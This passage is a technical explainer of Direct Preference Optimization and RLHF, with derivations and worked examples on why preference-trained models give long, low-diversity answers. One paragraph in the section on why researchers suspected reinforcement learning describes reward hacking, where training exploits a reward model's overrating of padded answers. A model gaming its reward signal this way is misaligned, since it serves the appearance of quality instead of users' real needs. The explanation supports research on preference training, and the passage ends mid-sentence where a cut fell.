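# Direct Preference Optimization and whether long, bland answers persist without reinforcement learning

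## Preference training and the complaint of long, bland answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Models trained with RLHF have a reputation for long answers that sound alike, which researchers have often attributed to the reinforcement learning. DPO serves the same purpose without reinforcement learning, so researchers can use it to test that explanation.

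### How RLHF works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model produces that answer. Researchers write this probability as $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. They call the model a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, and here the action is the whole answer.

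Pre-training on web text alone does not make a model follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that most later work builds on, which they used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors wrote example answers and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a *reward model* to the rankings. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. The last step used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO),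 adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

Rankings are not scores, and the reward model needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the gap between their scores:

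$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores.

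Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, a well-fitted reward model will score the longer answer one point higher, whatever the annotators' reasons.

With nothing to hold it back, the last step would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, however odd. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second copy, which stays frozen, serves as the *reference model*. Training then maximises

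$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give.

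The coefficient beta ($\beta$) controls how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. Shifting the policy to a 90/10 split in favor of that answer raises the average score by 0.4 and produces a KL divergence of 0.37. The penalty is beta times this divergence. With beta at 0.1, it is less than 0.04, far below the gain in score, but with beta at 2 it rises to 0.74 and exceeds the gain.

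Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The two common complaints about RLHF correspond roughly to failures of these two safeguards.

Reinforcement learning is used because text consists of discrete tokens, so ordinary gradient methods cannot trace a score back through a sampled answer to the policy that produced it. PPO instead learns by trial and error, limits how far each update can move the policy, and trains an extra "critic" network to estimate the expected score. Newer algorithms such as GRPO and RLOO, listed in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), drop the critic but still sample answers, score them and adjust the policy.

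### Why researchers suspected reinforcement learning

The complaint about length dates from the first products. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that InstructGPT could "give long hedging answers to simple questions". When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it said the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases. It attributed these problems to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues". The first explanation concerns the data and the second concerns the optimisation, and how much each contributes is still disputed.

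Most of the evidence on blandness concerns how varied the answers are. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models, meaning they put most of their probability on a few likely outputs. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that entropy fell continuously during an RLHF run. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF models gave less varied answers than SFT models, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes that result as its starting point. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) calls the loss of diversity "a fundamental shift caused by reinforcement-based alignment".

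That last claim is stronger than such comparisons support. An RLHF model differs from an SFT model in its training data (preference comparisons as well as demonstrations), its objective and its algorithm. If its answers are less varied, any of these three differences could be responsible. A fall in entropy during a reinforcement learning run is similarly weak evidence, because it doesn't show what another method would have done with the same preferences.

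Still, the suspicion had a plausible mechanism behind it. A reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so it will overrate some answers. Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates new answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, which amounts to a search for whatever the reward model overrates. If the reward model scores answers with extra paragraphs too highly, those answers beat the average and become more common in the next batch. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. A related argument applies to variety. Maximising the score concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answer, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. In 2023, Casper and colleagues blamed reward maximisation for such "mode collapse".

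DPO removes the search by training the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, using a classification loss that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. There is no separate reward model to exploit, and the policy generates no answers during training. So if the search causes the long and bland answers, DPO should reduce both problems. But DPO keeps the human preferences and the SFT starting point, and its mathematical target is the same penalised objective. If any of these is the cause, removing the search won't fix the problems. DPO itself may also make answers longer or blander.

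### Measuring length

Verbosity is length beyond what the content or the user's request needs. It is harder to measure than length itself, which can be counted in tokens or characters, because somebody has to decide how much is needed. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, chose 304 prompts for which a very short answer will do, wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each, and counted how many extra characters a model produced. When asked which planet is the largest in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the minimal answer, "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added diameters and comparisons with Earth.

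GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least verbose of the 76 models tested, with a typical excess of about 23 characters. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). The GPT-3.5 Turbo result fits poorly with OpenAI's 2022 complaint, since ChatGPT also came from the GPT-3.5 series. However, the test used trivia questions, one-line commands and near-empty messages, which show only one kind of verbosity.

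Most other prompts have no agreed minimum length. A beginner who asks for a tutorial, for example, needs a detailed answer. If training raises the average answer from 200 to 300 tokens, the extra hundred could be padding, or could be steps that the earlier answers wrongly left out. It is impossible to tell which from the token count alone.

Researchers want to know whether a model gives better answers or just longer ones. A common test is AlpacaEval, which gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The model's *win rate* is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more.

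Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for answer length with a regression that predicted the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline answer, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated to get the *length-controlled win rate*, which estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long.

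To test the correction, they told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed. Its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. The corrected rate is still somewhat sensitive to length, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports moving one model's between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths.

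This number measures quality with length taken out, so a model could make its answers twice as long and keep the same score. Anyone asking whether DPO lengthens answers also needs the token count.

### Measuring variety

Blandness, meaning generic and predictable answers, has no standard measure. Researchers usually measure *output diversity* instead, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and checking how much they differ.

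One way to measure the diversity of answers is to compare their wording, or *lexical diversity*. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes the standard measure as the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the total number. For example, the answers "Jupiter is the largest planet" and "The largest planet is Jupiter" together contain eight two-word sequences, six of them distinct, for a score of 0.75. Two identical copies of the first answer would score 0.5. Longer texts tend to score lower because they repeat common phrases more often, which is a serious drawback when the training method under study may also change length. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, instead divides the number of distinct sequences by the number that random draws would produce in a text of the same size.

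The two Jupiter sentences differ in wording but mean the same thing. To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Semantic diversity* is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common.

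The Vendi score expresses similarity as an effective number of distinct answers. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. For $n$ answers, one fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated), finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

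The score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when they are all unrelated. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.22. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that the score also depends on how common each answer is. If a model gives one answer nine times out of ten and an unrelated one once, the score is about 1.38, although there are two different answers. A drop in the score can therefore mean that unusual answers became rarer without disappearing.

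Post-training can appear to reduce or increase the diversity of a model's answers, depending on the measure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3, a family of open models available at each stage of training. Between the pre-trained model and the finished ones, semantic diversity (variety of meaning) fell from 0.32 to about 0.12, and the Vendi score fell from roughly 3.4 to 1.8. These two measures are not independent, since both use the same embeddings. Lexical diversity (variety of wording) held steady or rose. In creative writing, one version's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

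Some of a pre-trained model's variety consists of wrong answers, so not all of the variety it loses is worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues found that less than a tenth of the decline in variety on one programming test came from correct answers growing more alike, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

Low diversity is also different from a flat style. Diversity describes a set of answers, but a reader who asks once sees only one. A model that returned the same brilliant story 16 times would have a Vendi score of 1 without being bland, and another could produce 16 unrelated stories that were all dull. In the Olmo 3 experiment, a language model acting as judge chose the finished models' stories over the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike. Stock phrases like those OpenAI complained about in 2022 can also recur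 across thousands of different prompts, and repeated answers to a single prompt do not reveal that kind of sameness.

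## How DPO turns the RLHF objective into a classification loss

The penalised objective that RLHF maximises has an exact solution, which gives one best policy for each reward function. Rafailov and colleagues inverted that solution to write the reward in terms of the policy, which let them fit the policy directly to the preferences.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt $x$, both terms of that objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit inside one average:

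$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

Now build a new distribution. Multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

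Taking logarithms of this definition gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. If we put that expression for $r$ into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$, so the only way to raise this quantity is to shrink the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to work that predates DPO. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as the reference policy "tilted" by the exponentiated reward.

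Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and beta is 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, which is $Z$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. C has the highest reward and becomes the most common answer, but the policy still gives A or B almost half the time. Always answering C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. That is worse than the unchanged reference model's score of 0.70. The optimal policy scores 1.03.

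This balance depends heavily on beta. If beta is 0.1 and the rewards stay the same, the optimal policy gives C more than 99.99% of the time.

### From the policy back to the reward

Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ this way for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. RLHF instead uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$ gradually.

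Rafailov and colleagues instead treated the formula as a way to find the reward from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.03, and adding it to the last column of the table gives the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The three log-ratios in that column are each 1.03 below the reward, but neighbouring answers still differ by exactly 1.

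The gaps are all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. When we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both and cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_1) - h(y_2)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula no longer contains the intractable sum or the reward, so it predicts which answer people will prefer using only the policy and the reference model. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ replaces the reward, so researchers call it the *implicit reward*. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

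What remains is to fit the policy. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

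This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a classifier to choose between two labels. The input is a prompt with two answers, and the label records which one the annotator preferred. RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, but a separate network computes the scores. DPO therefore trains a reward model whose scores come from the language model itself. The same cancellation works when annotators rank several answers rather than compare two, and Rafailov and colleagues give a version of the loss for that case.

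Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a predictor with no restrictions on its form minimises the loss when the gap it predicts between two answers' implicit rewards equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first answer. If 73% of people prefer C to B, the log-odds are about 1, so the best gap is also about 1. A wider gap would increase the loss because the model would overestimate the share of people who prefer C.

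### What one training step does

In a hypothetical preference pair partway through training, with beta at 0.1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability has fallen to about a twentieth of the reference model's.

Multiplying by beta gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The logistic function turns that margin into a 62% chance that an annotator would prefer the chosen answer. The loss is −log(0.62), or about 0.47.

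To reduce the loss, training follows its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The part in round brackets gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight scales the update and equals the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. In this example it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38.

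Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and both log-ratios are zero. If the policy moves the wrong way and the margin drops to −0.5, the weight rises to 0.62. At a margin of 3, the weight is below 0.05 and the pair has almost no influence. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

A loss without this weight can ruin a model. Rafailov and colleagues tested unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, without the weight or the reference model. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training can keep improving the loss by making rejected answers less likely, which damages the rest of the model's language.

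Supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes preference training as *contrastive* because its loss compares answers and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. If the chosen answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones, length is one of the differences the model can learn.

However, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 produce the same margin of 0.5, and the same loss, as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the policy has made both answers less likely. Wills and colleagues note that doing well on these comparisons does not guarantee that the model will write better answers itself.

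### What "without loss of generality" covers

Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO avoids reinforcement learning without "loss of generality". One reason to doubt this is that DPO uses the policy as the reward model. A separate reward model can give any answer any score, but a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so DPO might be unable to learn some of the preferences that RLHF can.

Their equivalence theorem resolves the doubt by sorting reward functions into classes. Two reward functions belong to the same class if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, such as 5 extra points for every answer to one question. This shift doesn't change the gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry model makes the same predictions. The best policy also stays the same, because $Z$ absorbs the extra points.

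The theorem states that every class contains a reward function of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class contains only one. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function in the class gives this one. In the three-answer example, this turns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the log-ratios in the table, and they lead to the same preferences and best policy as the original rewards. So the requirement that probabilities add up to one only fixes the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal.

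The theorem requires beta to be positive and the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. Language models normally meet the second requirement because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero. An answer's probability can still be extremely small, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) warn in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for such answers.

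"Without loss of generality" is therefore a claim about which rewards DPO can express. It assumes that the policy can take any form, and it doesn't guarantee that training a real network on a limited set of comparisons will produce the right policy.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

For the two methods to end up with the same policy in practice, more has to hold. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that both reach the best policy for the true reward in an idealised setting, which comes down to four conditions:

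- People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- There is enough preference data, and it covers the answers that the policy might give.
- The policy can represent the optimal distribution. For RLHF, the reward model must also be able to represent the true reward.
- Training continues until it reaches the optimum, both for DPO's single loss and for the two stages of RLHF.

Wills and colleagues give an exact test for the Bradley-Terry condition. For any three answers, the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first must add up to zero. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, both log-odds are about 1, so the log-odds of preferring A to C must be about 2, or 88% of people. If the real figure is 73%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences form a consistent order. A larger network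 won't help, because the problem comes from giving each answer a single score. A standard RLHF reward model has the same limitation.

The loss applies only to answers in the data, so it matters which answers annotators compare. In the three-answer example, if they compare A with B but never see C, DPO can learn the correct ratio between A and B, but the loss is the same whether the policy gives C 10% of the time or 90%. The number of judgments per pair also matters, because with only one, the recorded preference is 100% to 0% and the log-odds are infinite.

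The condition on what the models can represent often fails to some degree. Shi and colleagues point out that the InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally expressive.

PPO and DPO use the reference model differently during training. PPO applies the KL penalty throughout, to answers the policy has just generated. DPO uses the reference model only to calculate log-ratios for answers in the dataset. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so a policy that has not yet reached that solution may have drifted further from the reference model than the penalty would allow.

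Another equivalence result holds however few comparisons there are. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optima if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. Both methods fit the same data with the same loss, and the reinforcement learning stage converts the fitted reward into a policy without adding information about what people prefer. Under these conditions, a small dataset with a bias towards long answers would affect both methods equally.

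Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO also requires a good enough reference model. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 by one point of reward, but the reference model gives answer 2 a hundred times as often. With beta at 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective still gives answer 2 about 37 times as often as answer 1. Yang and colleagues say the derivation fails in such cases because it assumes that the optimal policy favours the answer people prefer.

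But the algebra above doesn't use that assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which is the same one point of reward wherever the reference model started. With enough data and full training, DPO would reach the same 37-to-1 policy as RLHF. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimal policy prefers answer 2 here. Their condition is better understood as a test of whether the optimum DPO and RLHF share is good. They also argue that DPO's shrinking gradients could leave a policy stuck before it reaches that optimum, but that would violate the fourth condition.

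### What this means for long answers

The shared optimum fits in one line, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves for both methods. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

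Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. Considering only these two answers, the optimal policy gives the longer one 55% of the time when beta is 1, matching the annotators. This rises to 60% when beta is 0.5 and 88% when beta is 0.1. At low beta, a mild preference for length in the labels therefore becomes a strong one in the model, even without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

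Under the four conditions, removing PPO changes the training procedure but not the target. If the labels favor longer answers, DPO will favor them to the same degree as RLHF with the same beta. The two methods will also produce equally varied answers, because they arrive at the same distribution. If DPO and RLHF models differ in length or variety when the data, reference model and beta are the same, at least one of the conditions must have failed.

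### DPO in practice

In the standard procedure, the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the SFT model, asks people which they prefer, and trains on the results. The SFT model is also the reference model, so the answers in the data are ones it would plausibly write. But collecting new comparisons is expensive, so developers often reuse public datasets.

Rafailov and colleagues used three kinds of data in their experiments. For film reviews, they had a fine-tuned GPT-2 model write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, then used an automatic sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs per opening. For summaries of Reddit posts, they reused human comparisons of summaries from a different but similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations,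 each ending with two replies from an unidentified language model.

The dialogue data came without an SFT model, so the team made a reference model by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on only the chosen replies. This was meant to ensure that the reference model assigned those replies a reasonably high probability. The fix is sensible, but it complicates any study of length. If annotators tended to choose longer replies, the reference model will have learned to write longer replies before DPO begins. Comparing the DPO model with its reference model would then miss part of the effect of the annotators' preferences.

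Developers also have to choose beta. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and tried values from 0.05 to 5 on the film reviews. DPO has no separate penalty term, so beta scales the log-ratios instead. To create a margin of 1 between two answers, the policy must change their relative probability by a factor of 7.4 with beta at 0.5, or about 22,000 with beta at 0.1. Making each token of a 200-token answer about 5% more likely is enough to produce the larger change, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

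In each training step, the policy and the reference model both process the chosen and the rejected answer, and the program adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens under each model. These four totals go into the loss, and the optimiser then updates the policy. Because the pairs and the reference model never change, a developer can calculate the reference model's totals once, before training starts.

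RLHF with PPO usually involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. It also saves the time PPO spends generating answers one token at a time. Liu and colleagues note that the critic alone adds to the computation and memory PPO needs.

PPO needs the critic partly because of the same $Z$ that cancels in DPO. For any prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest penalised score a policy can achieve, which was 1.03 in the three-answer example. Subtracting a baseline of this kind from the scores makes PPO's updates less noisy, because a high score may reflect an easy prompt rather than a good answer. The critic has to estimate this baseline, which Rafailov and colleagues note can be difficult. DPO needs no baseline because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

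The drawback is that standard DPO learns only from the pairs it has, whereas PPO can use prompts that nobody has labelled. If the policy develops a new habit during DPO training, such as adding a summary to every answer, no one compares those answers with shorter ones.

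## What the theory predicts, and where DPO and RLHF part

DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy that is usually less varied than the preferences behind it, so switching methods cannot by itself restore that variety. The two methods can still produce different policies when a condition for sharing that optimum fails. Some of those failures could make answers longer or blander, and some affect PPO as much as DPO.

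### How a modest majority becomes near-unanimity

The shared optimum raises the odds in favour of the preferred answer to the power of 1/beta. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers that the reference model gives equally often, those odds are 1.5 to 1, and with beta at 0.1 the optimal policy gives that answer 98% of the time. The same calculation for other majorities and other values of beta gives:

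| Share of people who prefer the answer | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the same result in terms of $p$, the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to the alternative:

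$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Reported values of beta usually fall between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises people's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

A similar formula holds for more than two answers if people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. Here $p$ is the share of people who like the answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives the four options equal probability and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy recommends the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

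The loss can also make a model worse at solving problems. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the right answer. A model that matched those proportions would take two or three attempts on average to try coordinates. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy would take about 59.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to wording, and claim that the optimal policy would pick one of two synonyms nearly every time even if people hardly care which. That is true only at the low end of their range for beta. If people are split exactly evenly, the policy keeps the reference model's ratio at any beta. A 52% preference for one word becomes 69% when beta is 0.1, and beta has to be near 0.01 before the other word almost disappears.

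Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which training favours the majority's opinion and marginalises the minority's. They propose "preference matching" RLHF to keep the diversity of the feedback in the trained model.

Opinions are only one source of rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the reward itself and compare any two answers under the optimal policy:

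$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When the reference model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, reportedly a common value, make the higher-reward answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

When two answers earn the same reward, the second term vanishes and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. If the SFT model gives one of two equally good answers 15 times as often as the other, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of beta. Some of the sameness in a finished model's answers may therefore come from its SFT stage and remain after preference training.

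If both terms matter, the more likely answer under the optimal policy depends on beta. In one of their examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer has a reward of 1. The optimal policy gives the common answer a higher probability when beta is above about 0.13, and the rarer one a higher probability when beta is below it. Lowering beta can therefore make a rare answer more likely than a common one, but only if the reward model scores the rare answer higher.

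The 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that the objective reduces diversity "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Its experiments used reinforcement learning, but the formula also describes DPO's optimum.

This argument predicts low output diversity for both DPO and PPO. It doesn't predict dull answers, since a policy could converge on a vivid answer as easily as a generic one. It predicts that training will exaggerate people's length preferences equally in either direction, so answers should get longer only where people prefer longer ones.

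### Does the KL penalty preserve variety?

Rafailov and colleagues claim that the KL penalty preserves variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a formal counterpart, that with a KL penalty the optimal policy gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the reference model does. But this allows an answer to have a probability of one in $10^{43}$, which is too low for any user ever to see it.

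Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the other half of the objective, arguing that maximising the average reward pushes the policy towards one outcome and that the penalty only resists that push.

The 60/40 example supports the second account. With no penalty, the best policy would give the majority's answer every time. With beta at 2, it would give that answer only 55% of the time, which is closer to an even split than people's preferences are. Rafailov and colleagues were right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is often too weak to matter at the values of beta that developers use. With beta at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the less popular answer's probability falls below a tenth once more than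 about 56% of people prefer the other answer.

Slocum and colleagues do identify a real problem with the penalty, which is that one coefficient does two jobs. The KL term splits into two parts:

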